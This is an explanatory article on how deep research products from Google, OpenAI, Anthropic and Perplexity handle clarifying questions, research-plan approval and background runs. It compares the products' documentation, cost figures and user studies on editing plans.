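# Plan approval, clarifying questions and background execution in deep research products

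## What a deep research run does and where a person can direct it

Deep research is a feature of AI chat assistants that takes one request, searches and reads the web for several minutes or longer, and returns a long report with links to its sources. A deep research run is one such job. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity each offer a version of the feature. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) defines it similarly, as a closed loop that takes in a complex question and produces a structured answer, usually long and with citations. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Goyal, 2025) instead defines a task as deep research if it requires searching across many concepts and reasoning about them along the way, and treats the long report as incidental.

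Google launched first, announcing Deep Research on 11 December 2024 for paying users of its assistant, Gemini (Citron, 2024, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*). OpenAI added its version to ChatGPT on 2 February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025, *Introducing deep research*), and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, followed on 14 February. Two days later, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research* that the three products did effectively the same thing, which was to collect information from many websites and have a model turn it into a report. Anthropic added a feature called Research to its assistant, Claude, on 15 April 2025. *Claude takes research to new places* (Anthropic, 2025) describes it as a series of searches that build on each other.

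Willison's judgment holds for the machinery, but less well for what the products let a person decide. From launch, Google's version drew up a plan and waited for the user to revise or approve it. OpenAI's launch post describes no such pause. The user enters a query, a sidebar summarises the steps and sources, and a notification arrives at the end. That gap has since narrowed. The 27 November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a proposed plan that the user can modify before the research begins.

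### From request to report

In an ordinary chat, a language model answers straight from the prompt, in seconds. In the talk *How Deep Research Works*, Sridhar and Selvan (2025), an engineer and the product manager of Google's deep research product, explain why they wanted something slower. Their test question was what it takes to get an athletic scholarship for shot put. Chatbots tended to tell the user to talk to coaches, find out how far they needed to throw and keep their grades up, but the user needed the actual distances and grades. So the team let the model browse for longer before it answered, up to about five minutes. Selvan attributed that limit, half jokingly, to a shortage of chips.

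A run begins with a research plan, a list of sub-questions or steps the system proposes to follow. *Deep Research* sorts plans by how their parts depend on each other. Some parts can run in parallel, some have to wait for an earlier result, and some plans branch like a tree, with the system abandoning branches that lead nowhere. Most real questions mix these. For example, a system can look up the throwing standards of several college divisions at once, but it can't sensibly shortlist colleges until it knows which standard the athlete meets.

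The system then searches, reads the results, and decides what to look for next based on what is still missing. In Sridhar's example, it has found the qualifying standards for Division I of American college sport but nothing yet on Divisions II and III, so it searches for those. Some gaps are harder to detect. A search for the best roller coaster for children may return a list of the top ten roller coasters, and the model has to detect that the list doesn't cover which ones are best for children.

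This loop separates a deep research run from older ways of connecting a model to documents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which software fetches the passages most similar to the question and the model answers from those. In a deep research run, each result can change the next search. The model also decides when to stop, unless it reaches a time limit first. According to Google's product page *Gemini Deep Research* (June 2026 version), the model starts writing once it determines that it has gathered enough information, and it balances completeness against computing use and the user's wait.

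Writing the report can require combining facts from different pages. To price a scuba certificate at a nearby dive centre, one of Sridhar's examples, the system needs the course structure from one page and the fees from another, and it has to confirm that both pages describe the same course. Google adds that Gemini critiques its own report in several passes. In Anthropic's design, a lead agent hands parts of the question to other copies of the model, and a separate citation agent then goes through the documents and the report to find the passage that supports each claim. Much of what the system reads is left out of the report, and Gemini's interface lists the sources it read separately from the sources it used.

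None of this guarantees a better answer than a quick search. In October 2026 a podcast host asked all four products about fitting a heat pump in a Sacramento home and the rebates and tax credits available. TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ordinary web search, which he ran as a control, took two and a half minutes and got all the key facts on rebates and tax credits right. ChatGPT's deep research took four minutes and got the tax credit wrong. Perplexity and Claude did well, while Gemini relied on blogs and vendors and needed heavy correction. One question isn't enough to rank four products, and the write-up is AI-generated text that people reviewed. Still, the result fits Goyal's definition. If a handful of official pages settle a question, the search has little to fan out over, and the extra steps are more likely to introduce errors than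 to improve the answer.

### How large a run is

The fullest public figures come from Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a page for developers who build on the same kind of agent. The figures are in tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. As of 1 November 2026, Google estimates that a typical task might take about 80 searches, 250,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens, and cost $1 to $3. For its Max version, meant for jobs such as due diligence on a company, Google estimates up to 160 searches, about 900,000 input tokens and 80,000 output tokens, at a cost of $3 to $7.

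The input figures overstate how much new material the agent reads. Google expects 50 to 70 per cent of the input to be cached, meaning text the model processed at an earlier step and takes in again. That leaves roughly 75,000 to 125,000 new tokens in a typical task, about the length of a book.

Independent measurements vary a good deal. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes several research agents that a university team entered in TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. Over 119 topics, the agent that wrote the longest reports averaged 31 searches, about 700,000 input tokens (a little over half of them cached) and $2.82 per report. That is less than half of Google's number of searches but nearly three times its number of input tokens, so the number of searches is a poor measure of how much work a run involves. The reports averaged 937 words, which means the agent processed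 about 750 input tokens for each word it delivered.

At the lower end, *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) covers 18 runs by an OpenAI agent and 18 by an Anthropic agent, all submitted on 12 October 2026. The OpenAI agent averaged about 14 search queries a run and the Anthropic agent about 11, but the OpenAI agent's reports had about 17 citations each and the Anthropic agent's about 53. The Anthropic agent had a tool for fetching web pages in every run but never used it, so it read only the text its searches returned.

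Even a modest run uses far more tokens than an ordinary chat. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Run times also vary by product. OpenAI gave a range of 5 to 30 minutes at launch, while Perplexity claimed 2 to 4 minutes, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025). Google expects most tasks on its developer agent to finish within 20 minutes.

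These numbers matter because they affect how often the user can correct the system. In a chat, the user sees each answer and can correct a misunderstanding in the next message. A deep research run may make dozens of searches between messages, each building on the system's initial interpretation of the request.

### One request, three readings

Suppose a town council officer asks one of the four products, "Should the town replace its diesel buses with electric ones?" The officer hasn't specified what would make the answer yes.

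The system may treat this as a question about cost. It then looks up the prices of buses, chargers and a stronger grid connection at the depot, as well as diesel and electricity prices, grants, and how long the batteries last. The natural sources are tender documents and operators' accounts, and the report ends with a lifetime cost per bus.

The system may instead take the request to be about emissions. It then needs to find out how the local grid generates its power, how much carbon battery production releases, and how much exhaust the current buses leave in the streets. The sources are mostly scientific and official studies, and the report ends with a figure in tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

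A town with hard winters may care most about whether the buses will run in January. The system then has to look up how much range a bus loses when the cabin heater draws on the battery, and what operators in other cold towns have found. It also needs the lengths of the town's own routes, which the officer might have to supply because they may not be on the web. The resulting report ends with a list of routes an electric bus could or could not complete.

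The three reports could give different recommendations even if every citation were sound: buy now, wait for a grant, or keep some diesels for the longest routes. A system may try to cover all three readings, but it can only run so many searches. At Google's typical 80, an even split leaves about 27 for each reading. Sridhar and Selvan make a related point about research on a company, where a general reader wants to know what the firm does and a banker wants detailed financials and a cash-flow model. They argue that this difference should change which questions the agent pursues and which sources it browses, as well as how the report reads.

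A report on cost alone may contain no error that would alert the officer that it leaves out winter. Either a person or the system has to choose how to interpret the request, and that choice is easier to change at some points in the run than at others.

### Five points of control

A point of control is a moment in a run when a person can change what the system does next. The officer has up to five, depending on the product. OpenAI's help page lists the steps of a run in nearly the same order, but no step covers the time when the user is away.

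1. The question comes first. The officer can write "over fifteen years, counting grants" or "on our longest route in January", and so settle the reading before the system has done anything. The system may also ask a clarifying question, one about what the user wants. As of November 2026 OpenAI lists this as something ChatGPT may do.

2. Next come the plan and the sources. A plan with six steps on price and none on cold weather gives the reading away while it is still cheap to change. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Deep Research tool is here*, a report on the 2024 launch, has an example of such an edit: a user who wants a report on heat pumps could tell Gemini at this stage to put government rebates first, or to leave them out. ChatGPT users can also confine the search to sites they name. A product can have this point of control and leave it closed, as Google's developer agent does unless the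 programmer switches plan review on.

3. The run in progress offers another chance in some products. OpenAI added live progress and interruption to ChatGPT's deep research in February 2026. An officer who sees search after search on battery prices can break in and ask for evidence from cold towns before the writing starts.

4. Some limits hold while the officer is away. The run can continue on the provider's servers during a council meeting, and nobody is there to object to a bad turn. Anything meant to restrain the system in that time has to be in place beforehand, such as a cap on its running time, a list of permitted sites or a bar on certain actions. In ChatGPT, for instance, deep research can read from the apps a user has connected but does not use their write functions.

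5. The finished report is the last point. The officer can follow the links, ask for a section to be expanded, or order a second run. Checking is real work: OpenAI warned at launch that its reports could contain invented facts, could fail to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often conveyed uncertainty badly. A follow-up request can also bring in the winter evidence, provided the officer has noticed that it isn't there.

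## Clarifying questions before the run starts

The council officer could rule out two of the three readings of the bus question with one answer before the search begins, but whether the officer can give that answer depends on the product.

### Which products ask

ChatGPT's deep research has asked clarifying questions since soon after its launch. In OpenAI's (2025) transcript from its members' forum in March 2025, the host remarks that members had found it asking them before it started. As of November 2026, OpenAI doesn't state when ChatGPT will ask, so an officer who writes a vague request can't count on being asked to clarify it.

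Google's app relies on its plan instead. The steps in the January 2026 version of Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* go from the prompt to the plan with no question in between. In Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*, Selvan advises users not to labour over the first prompt, because they can correct the plan. According to Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time*, the edit button returns the user to a chat, where each suggestion produces a revised plan. The officer can therefore bring up winter, but has to think of it without the reminder a good question would provide.

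Perplexity's first version started at once. The software engineer Chua (2025), in *Thoughts on Perplexity Deep Research, after 24 hours of heavy use*, disliked having to write long prompts and guess what the system might get wrong, then wait about 15 minutes before he could correct a bad guess. When he asked for the early history of the web, the report covered the internet in general and its predecessor, ARPAnet. This is one user's account of a product about a day old. The Tech Outlook (2026) reports that Perplexity released a new version and interface in February 2026, so this behaviour may have changed.

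Claude's practice is the least clear of the four. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*, the user turns Research on and asks a question, and Claude "will kick off the research process". The page doesn't mention clarifying questions. Anthropic has also published the prompt for the lead agent that directs its research runs. ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, a Chinese translation of Anthropic's engineering article, reproduces that prompt in English. In it, Anthropic tells the agent that "No clarifications will be given, therefore use your best judgment" and instructs it not to try to ask the user anything.

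The prompt has the agent infer the missing information, including what the user probably cares about most and what form the answer should take. For a question that calls for several perspectives, the agent should define three to five and assign them to subagents, which are copies of the model that work under it. The prompt's example is "What causes obesity?", which the agent might split into genetic, environmental, psychological, socioeconomic and biomedical research. The agent could cover all three readings of the bus question by assigning costs, emissions and winter range to separate subagents, but only if it thought to include winter range.

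Anthropic argues that the agent should work independently because each finding can change the next search. This is a decent argument for not interrupting the agent every few minutes. It is a weak argument against asking the user one question at the start, when the agent has found nothing yet and the user is still at the keyboard.

The ban also applies only to the lead agent. Claude could still ask questions in the ordinary chat before handing the request over. Anthropic's help page advises users whose research hasn't started to tell Claude to "use the research tool", which suggests that the chat model decides when to begin and could ask questions first. Neither the help page nor the published prompt describes it asking any, and the prompt dates from mid-2025.

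### From the prompt to the research brief

In ChatGPT, the model that asks the questions isn't the model that does the research. OpenAI, in the August 2026 version of its guide for developers, breaks the process into three steps:

1. A smaller model, such as GPT-4.1, asks the user about preferences, goals or constraints.
2. A smaller model then combines the original prompt with the answers and writes a longer, more detailed prompt. This is the research brief, the full written instruction for the research.
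3. The deep research model receives the brief and carries it out.

A developer who calls the deep research model directly gets only the final research step. OpenAI warns that the model needs a complete prompt and won't ask for missing context or fill it in. The developer has to provide everything a clarifying step would have found out, along with at least one data source, such as web search or a file store.

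OpenAI's sample request illustrates what "complete" means. It asks for the economic impact of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, on healthcare systems, with specific figures and measurable outcomes. It prioritises peer-reviewed research, health organisations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports as sources, and states that the purpose is to inform health policy or financial modelling. A comparable request about buses would give the town's routes and winter temperatures, the number of years of costs to count, and what would settle the decision.

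Developers can also rebuild the missing steps. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* has sample code for a chain of four agents. A triage agent decides whether the request lacks context. If it does, a clarifying agent asks two or three questions. An instruction builder then writes the brief, and a research agent does the searching. The clarifying agent and the instruction builder run on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, while the research agent runs on OpenAI's o3-deep-research. The stronger model therefore works from the weaker model's interpretation of the request without checking it.

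The clarifying agent also has no search tool, and OpenAI's sample instructions for the same job in the developer guide forbid any research. It can therefore ask only about ambiguities it can identify from its training. If a cold-weather problem with a particular type of bus came to light last month, the agent's questions won't reflect it.

The instruction builder sends its brief straight to the research agent, so the user can't read it first. Under OpenAI's rules for the brief, the builder must include every detail the user gave, must not invent any, and must describe necessary but unstated points as open. But the rules also tell the builder to add key attributes to consider, requests for tables where they would help, and preferred sources, which for product research means official sites such as manufacturers' pages.

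Suppose the officer types only the one-line question about buses. A brief that follows these rules might read as follows (this example is constructed):

> I want to know whether my town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Compare purchase price, charging equipment, energy and maintenance costs, and carbon emissions. Include a table of the leading models with their price and range. Prefer manufacturers' own pages. I have no specific constraint on budget or timescale.

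The brief has already shaped the answer, even though it contains no invented facts about the town. Its list of attributes covers cost and emissions but omits winter. Range is in the table, but the preference for manufacturers' pages means the figures will probably be the advertised ones, not those recorded by operators in cold towns. The officer also hadn't mentioned a budget constraint, but never said there wasn't one.

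OpenAI's rules also have the instruction builder write the brief in the first person, as if the user were speaking. The research agent then can't tell the officer's wishes from the instruction builder's additions, so it can't treat the additions as more open to revision. A developer could easily fix this by marking the additions and showing the brief to the user before the search begins. ChatGPT users can edit a proposed plan, which may expose some of the same assumptions, but OpenAI's help page doesn't mention the rewritten prompt or explain how the plan relates to it.

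### Training a model to ask

In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to question users before a deep research run and measured the effect on the reports. Most of the team work at Alibaba, and one of the four research agents they tested was Alibaba's own Qwen Deep Research.

The tasks are deliberately vague versions of those in DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 detailed research tasks with scoring rubrics. GPT-4.1 removed the explicit constraints from each task and kept them as a list of things the user wanted but had not said. It then added to the list any rubric requirements that searching could not settle because they depended on the user's preferred focus.

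Another model turned each list into a branching set of questions, some of which arise only after a particular answer. One question in a set about how a group of large firms is involved in AI is whether the user cares about the firms' market offerings or their internal strategy. If the answer is internal strategy, the next question is whether strategic direction or staff development matters more. Luo and colleagues followed different branches to get 371 question paths and 2,347 dialogue turns from 50 tasks.

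They used these dialogues to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training favours the ones that score well. A question's score was

2 × (similarity to the closest unstated wish) + (format score).

The similarity score has a maximum of 1. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two questions at once and 0 for more, so a perfect question earns 3 points.

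A model trained only on prepared dialogues began well, but in later turns it drifted off topic and repeated questions even after the user had called them redundant. Luo and colleagues therefore added training dialogues with a simulated user, along with penalties for straying and repetition. Under their formula, the first repeated question scores −3 at best and the second −7, much lower than a question that is merely dull.

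The test used the other 50 tasks, also made vague. The trained model questioned a simulated user for nine turns, a larger model condensed the dialogue into a brief, and a research agent wrote the report. About 36% of the trained model's questions matched something on the user's list, and together they uncovered about 27% of the list. The corresponding figures were 11% and 7% for OpenAI's clarifying step, and 9% and 6% for Qwen's. The paper swaps the definitions of these two measures in one place, but how they change with dialogue length fits the definitions used here.

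The OpenAI figures come from running OpenAI's published template for developers on GPT-4.1, because Luo and colleagues could not test the ChatGPT app this way. The trained model had an advantage because the similarity software that supplied its training reward also determined which questions the simulated user treated as relevant.

The reports improved too. These are the overall scores that Luo and colleagues give for the vague tasks:

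| Research agent | No questions | Provider's own clarifying step | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.39 | 40.72 | 43.65 |
| Gemini | 39.41 | not tested | 45.27 |
| OpenAI | 36.62 | 40.26 | 44.86 |
| Tavily | 39.42 | not tested | 42.14 |

Asking clarifying questions raises scores by 2.7 to 8.2 points over asking nothing, mostly by improving content. With OpenAI's agent, the comprehensiveness score rose by about 10 points and the readability score by about 2.

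These gains may be somewhat overstated. Part of the simulated user's list came from the scoring rubric, so each useful answer passed a hint about the marking scheme into the brief. This favors methods that ask questions over those that don't. Unlike most council officers, the simulated user also has exact requirements and answers every question, however many it gets.

A second benchmark, PDR-Bench, avoids the problem with the rubric. It pairs research tasks with profiles of real users, and Luo and colleagues left its tasks unchanged. IntentRL raised the personalisation scores of all four agents by 0.4 to 0.8 points, from starting scores between 5.3 and 6.6. Qwen's own clarifying step lowered its personalisation score from 5.73 to 4.59 and its content quality score from 6.71 to 5.29, so asking questions can make a product's report worse.

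With Gemini's agent, two earlier question-asking methods, Learn-to-Ask and CollabLLM, scored 43.66 and 43.13 on the vague tasks, achieving most of IntentRL's gain. A third, Tell Me More, scored only 40.56, and with Tavily's agent it scored slightly below asking no questions. On Rigorous Bench, whose tasks often involve recent events, most of the earlier methods made little difference. Luo and colleagues suggest that the questioning models couldn't identify ambiguities about developments missing from their training data. The clarifying agent in OpenAI's sample code has the same weakness because it can't search.

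Luo and colleagues also ran the original, detailed tasks, where questions raised the overall score only from 45.21 to 46.76. They attribute the small gain to how much the tasks already specified. A detailed request with no questions thus scored 45.21, almost the same as the 45.27 that the best of the four agents reached from a vague request and nine turns of questions. Writing down what one wants seems to work about as well as answering questions about it. The case for questions is that many people don't know which details matter until someone asks.

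### When a question is worth the user's time

Report scores leave out the user's time, which a rough sum can bring in. The formula and the inputs below are constructed for illustration. Let *p* be the chance that the system misreads the request, *r* the share of misreadings that the question would remove, *L* the minutes lost to a wrong run, and *q* the minutes it takes to read and answer. Asking saves *p* × *r* × *L* minutes on average and costs *q*, so it pays when

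*p* × *r* × *L* > *q*, or equivalently *p* > *q* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a run takes 30 minutes, the top of the range OpenAI gave at launch, and a clarifying question takes one minute to answer and prevents half of all misreadings. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a misreading is above 1 / (0.5 × 30), or about 7%. With the 15-minute wait that Chua describes, the threshold is about 13%. If the user does other work during the 30-minute run, and a wrong report wastes only 10 minutes of their time, it is 20%.

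The bus question is well above all of these thresholds. If the three readings were equally likely and the system pursued only one, it would have a two in three chance of misreading the question. If the officer had asked for lifetime cost per bus over fifteen years, counting grants, that chance might be a few per cent, and the system should start without asking.

The least certain input is *r*. Half is optimistic if clarifying questions are as poor as the ones Luo and colleagues measured. If *r* were only 0.07, the share of the user's unstated wishes that OpenAI's template uncovered, the threshold for a 30-minute run would be about 48%. The two quantities aren't the same, because a single question can remove the one misreading that matters without uncovering a dozen minor wishes. Still, this suggests that the quality of the question matters more than the length of the run.

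The same stand-in gives a rough estimate of how many questions to ask. In the IntentRL experiment, three turns uncovered about 14% of the user's wishes and nine turns about 27%. At half a minute a turn, three turns would save the user time if the chance of misreading the request were above 35%, and nine turns only if it were above 55%. Report quality peaked at nine turns, but a user who wants to save time should usually prefer fewer.

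The calculation assumes that the user notices the wrong report and loses only time. If the officer instead takes a cost-only report to the council and the town buys buses that can't finish their routes in January, the loss is far more than 30 minutes, and asking is worthwhile even at a much lower chance of error. The calculation also assumes that the officer is still there to answer, so that *q* is one minute. If the question appears after they have left for a two-hour meeting, the run waits two hours. This is a good reason to use a small, fast model to generate the question immediately, even if a stronger model would produce a better one a few minutes later.

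### Questions that do not help

A good question for the officer would be, "What would decide this for you: lifetime cost, emissions, or whether the buses can complete your routes in winter?" Each answer leads to different searches, and the officer can reply in a few words. Asking whether the officer wants the findings in a table or a written report would be useless.

The officer's answer to the second question wouldn't change what the system looks up, though the question is easy to answer and may make the officer feel consulted. A simple test for any clarifying question is whether two plausible answers would lead to different searches. If they wouldn't, the system can choose a format itself and easily change it afterwards. Luo and colleagues' results fit this, since asking improved readability only slightly and most of the benefit came from what the reports covered.

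Some questions matter to the search but come before the user knows enough to answer them. The answer to "Should the buses charge overnight at the depot or at stops along the route?" would change the research, but an officer who has never bought an electric bus won't know it. An answer like "whatever is normal" is a sign that the user doesn't know, but the brief may record it as a preference. It is better to leave the choice of charging open and have the run compare the two, or to ask about something the officer does know, such as the length of the longest route and how long buses stand at the depot. Offering options with a line on what each would mean also helps, because the user learns a little before choosing.

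Too many questions wear people out, so they give shorter replies or start to accept every suggestion. When Luo and colleagues extended the dialogue from nine turns to twelve with a simulated user, which can't get tired, the model uncovered only slightly more of the user's wishes and the reports got worse. Their training rewards asking one question at a time, and OpenAI's sample clarifying agent asks two or three in all. OpenAI's triage step seems like the better safeguard, since it can skip the questions when the request is clear. If the system does ask, the question most likely to change the search should come first, in case the user answers only one.

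The remaining failure is the hardest for a user to spot because it happens when nobody replies. OpenAI's sample code answers "No preference." to any question without a prepared answer, so that the demonstration can run without a person. In a real product, the same line would record a missing reply as a lack of preference. If an officer closed the laptop before the question about winter appeared, the system would proceed as if the officer had said winter didn't matter. The instruction builder would then describe the point as open, and the research agent would be free to ignore it.

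A system that can't wait forever for an answer needs a default. It could record "no answer" instead of "no preference" and choose the broadest reading of the request, such as a shorter look at cost, emissions and winter range together. The report should then state the assumption in its first lines, so that an officer who reads only the opening learns there was a choice to make. For example, it could state that the officer did not specify what would decide the matter and that the comparison gives all three factors equal weight.

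## Reading, editing and approving the research plan

If the officer never gets a question about winter, or misses it, they can still notice that winter is missing when they read the research plan. Google and OpenAI both document a step where the user can review the plan, but their products seem to differ in what happens if the user ignores that step.

### What each product shows

In Google's app, Gemini presents the plan on a card with two buttons, "Edit plan" and "Start research". Sridhar and Selvan demonstrated it using the example of an investor who wants to learn about breakthroughs in small nuclear reactors and find interesting companies in the supply chain. They compared Gemini to a good analyst, who explains the approach before starting work. The card is also meant to set expectations, since people often ask Gemini for things like the weather or a joke, which don't benefit from a five-minute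 wait.

ChatGPT now has a similar step. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* describes a hands-on test in which a journalist asked ChatGPT to compare social media use across age groups. ChatGPT first showed a summary of what it planned to research. The journalist was imagining a product for people aged 35 to 50, so he pressed the edit button and told ChatGPT to focus on them. The published surveys used other age bands, so ChatGPT substituted the closest ones, such as 35 to 54, and noted the discrepancy in the report.

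OpenAI added this step after the February 2025 launch. An undated TechFinitive article presents it as part of the update that let users choose websites. That may well be the February 2026 update that brought live progress and interruption, but the earliest firmly dated source for the plan is the November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page.

Claude's research system also makes a plan, but for its own use. In Anthropic's published design, the lead agent writes the plan and works from it, and the June 2026 version of the help page doesn't mention user approval. For Perplexity, the best evidence is still Chua's account of the first version, which may be out of date. Users of either product can get some of the benefit of reviewing a plan by asking for one in an ordinary chat, correcting it, and pasting it into the research request.

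Mistral, a smaller French AI developer, also describes a plan step in its documentation page *Deep Research*, which covers a feature that is now legacy. Users could add, remove or reorder steps directly, or ask for changes in the chat.

### If the user does nothing

TechFinitive reports that ChatGPT's Start button shows a countdown, and that the research begins automatically if the user makes no changes within 60 seconds. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention the countdown, so the evidence for it is a single test of one version.

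Google's app appears to wait for the user. The January 2026 version of Google's help page lists clicking "Start research" as a step the user takes and mentions no timer, though it doesn't state what happens to a plan the user leaves untouched. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which nothing runs until the user presses "Accept" or types the word.

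The countdown is defensible because it can save time. Suppose the officer submits the question and leaves for a two-hour meeting. If the product waits for approval, the officer returns to an unread plan and a run that will take another 30 minutes. If it starts by itself, the officer returns to a finished report. If the report is wrong, the officer can correct the plan and run it again, finishing no later than if the product had waited. The main drawbacks are that the wrong report uses up a run from the monthly allowance, on subscriptions that have one, and that the officer may accept a polished report on the wrong question.

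The countdown is harder to justify when the user is still at the keyboard, because sixty seconds is enough to read a six-line plan but may not be enough to work out what it leaves out. When the timer starts the run, the user has not approved the plan.

### Google's developer version in three calls

Developers who build on Google's agent control the plan step through a setting called `collaborative_planning`. With it, a run takes at least two calls to Google's servers, and three if the user wants changes:

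1. **Request a plan.** The program sends the question with the setting on. The agent returns a plan instead of a report.
2. **Refine it.** The program sends the requested change, along with a reference to the previous exchange, and keeps the setting on. Google's example concerns a plan for research on its own AI chips, and asks for more on how they differ from competitors' hardware and less on their history. The program can repeat this call as often as the user likes.
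3. **Approve and execute.** The program refers back to the latest plan and turns the setting off, or leaves it out. The agent then does the research.

The setting is off by default. If the developer leaves it out of the first call, Google's agent starts its research immediately, so an application has an approval step only if its developer builds one. Users of an application without one have no obvious way to know that the agent could have provided a plan.

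Google's example includes the message "Plan looks good!" in the third call, but the setting starts the research, not the message. If a developer forgot the setting in the second call, a request for changes would therefore act as an approval, and the agent would start researching without showing the user the revised plan.

The third call doesn't require a person either. A program could request a plan and approve it a second later without showing it to anyone. If a company claims that its research agent works from approved plans, a program may have approved them.

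### Why Google shows a plan instead of asking

The fullest explanation comes from the product's developers, interviewed in Latent Space's *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025). They started from the problem of vague requests. Someone who types "tell me about batteries" might want the latest innovations or the details of one battery chemistry. An intern would respond with a string of questions, but the team decided against that because people new to a subject often don't know what there is to ask about. A plan gives them a first breakdown of the topic, which they can learn from and correct in the same step.

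In the interview's demonstration, the presenter asked Gemini to explain how milk and meat regulations differ between the United States and Europe. The presenter then asked for labelling requirements as well, and Gemini added a seventh step to the plan to cover them. Latent Space calls this an "editable chain of thought". A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and here the user can change part of it before it has any effect.

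This helps beginners who couldn't have answered a clarifying question, but only if they engage with the plan. In early rounds of testing, Google's team saw nobody edit it. Users could already change the plan by typing in the chat, and the team added an edit button mainly to make them aware of this. In a February 2025 interview, the team said that most people still just hit start, but gave no percentage. Habits may have changed since then.

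The team's fallback argument is that a plan is useful even to people who don't edit it, because they can see from it why they are getting a particular report. That is plausible for people who look at the plan, but a count of edits can't distinguish someone who read it carefully and changed nothing from someone who hit start without reading it.

Teaching the user through the plan also has a drawback that the team didn't discuss. A newcomer who learns what a topic covers from a six-line plan will tend to judge whether those six lines are sensible, and the plan won't help them notice if something is missing.

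### Choosing the sources

Google and OpenAI both let the user choose sources just before the plan appears. In ChatGPT, the user can list particular websites, and the run stays within them by default. If the user turns on "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search", ChatGPT gives the listed sites more weight but still searches the rest of the web. It can also read files the user uploads and, where permissions allow, automatically has access to eligible connected apps such as Google Drive or SharePoint.

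Google's app uses Google Search as its default source. Users can add their Gmail or Drive, upload files, or attach notebooks from NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a set of documents. They can also deselect Google Search to limit the run to the remaining sources. The help page doesn't describe a way to specify individual websites. Mistral's version, by contrast, temporarily disabled connected sources and document libraries during research.

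These choices can matter as much as a line in the plan. If the officer restricts the run to government sites, it might find grants and emissions data but no operators' records of winter range, even if the plan's line on winter is good. Restricting a run to named sites makes sense when the user knows where the answer is, for example in a particular regulator's decisions. The officer doesn't know this, so it is safer to put a few transport agencies first and leave the rest of the web open.

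The officer can upload a spreadsheet with the lengths of the town's routes. Without those lengths, the system could find excellent evidence on winter range but have nothing to compare it with.

Mozannar and colleagues give a small example of why a person's knowledge of sources is valuable. A user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent sensibly plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger. The request was clear, so it would not have prompted a clarifying question, but the user can see the wrong assumption in the plan.

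The user picks sources before seeing the plan, so it helps to check that the two match once the plan appears. ChatGPT users who find a mismatch later can still change the sources during the run.

### Whether editing improves the result

The largest relevant experiment found that editing made plans slightly worse on average. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people work with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and comparatively weak model. The tasks were simulated everyday errands, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking flights. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, while others had to accept it. Separately, some could correct each action as the assistant carried it out.

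Three of the six initial plans were correct and three were flawed. He et al. scored every plan from 1 to 5. The trust figures below come from participants who saw the plan but couldn't edit it. Each range covers two groups, those who could correct the later actions and those who couldn't.

| Task | Score of the original plan | Average score after editing | Share who trusted the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
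| Currency exchange | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 80–89% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 | 79–89% |
| Television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 90–97% |
| Alarm | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% |

Editing helped with only one plan, the currency exchange. The assistant had put two transactions into one step, but it could carry out only one action per step, so it always dropped a transaction. Participants could fix this by splitting the step. Only 10 to 13% of those who could edit got a correct result, compared with none of those who couldn't. For the alarm, whose original plan was already correct, editing lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%.

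The study's design partly explains the average drop. Half of the tasks started with a plan that scored 5 out of 5, so editing could only lower the score or leave it unchanged. But participants also failed to repair the two flawed plans, even though they earned a small cash bonus for every high-quality plan. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and left participants less confident in the plan.

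Averaged across the table, about 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the correct ones, so their trust was almost useless for predicting whether a plan would work. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate.

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. All of them had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it. Testing it would require comparing tidy and untidy versions of the same flawed plan. To learn whether seeing a plausible plan raises trust in a wrong final result, researchers would also need a group that saw no plan.

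A smaller study had more favourable results, at least on how editing feels. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which an AI agent proposes a plan for a research task and the user can edit the steps, reassign them or run them one at a time. Sixteen researchers, mostly doctoral students in computer science, used it on open questions from their own projects and did a comparable task with an ordinary chat interface to the same agent.

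The researchers edited about a third of the plan steps (28 of 86), added 12 and deleted 4. They gave Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly, and the median for usefulness was 3.5 for both.

Cocoa users could inspect the result of one step and then change the next, which a single approval at the start doesn't allow. Even the gain in control, then, may not come from editing a plan before the run. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with a chat agent that had an editable plan would have separated these effects better.

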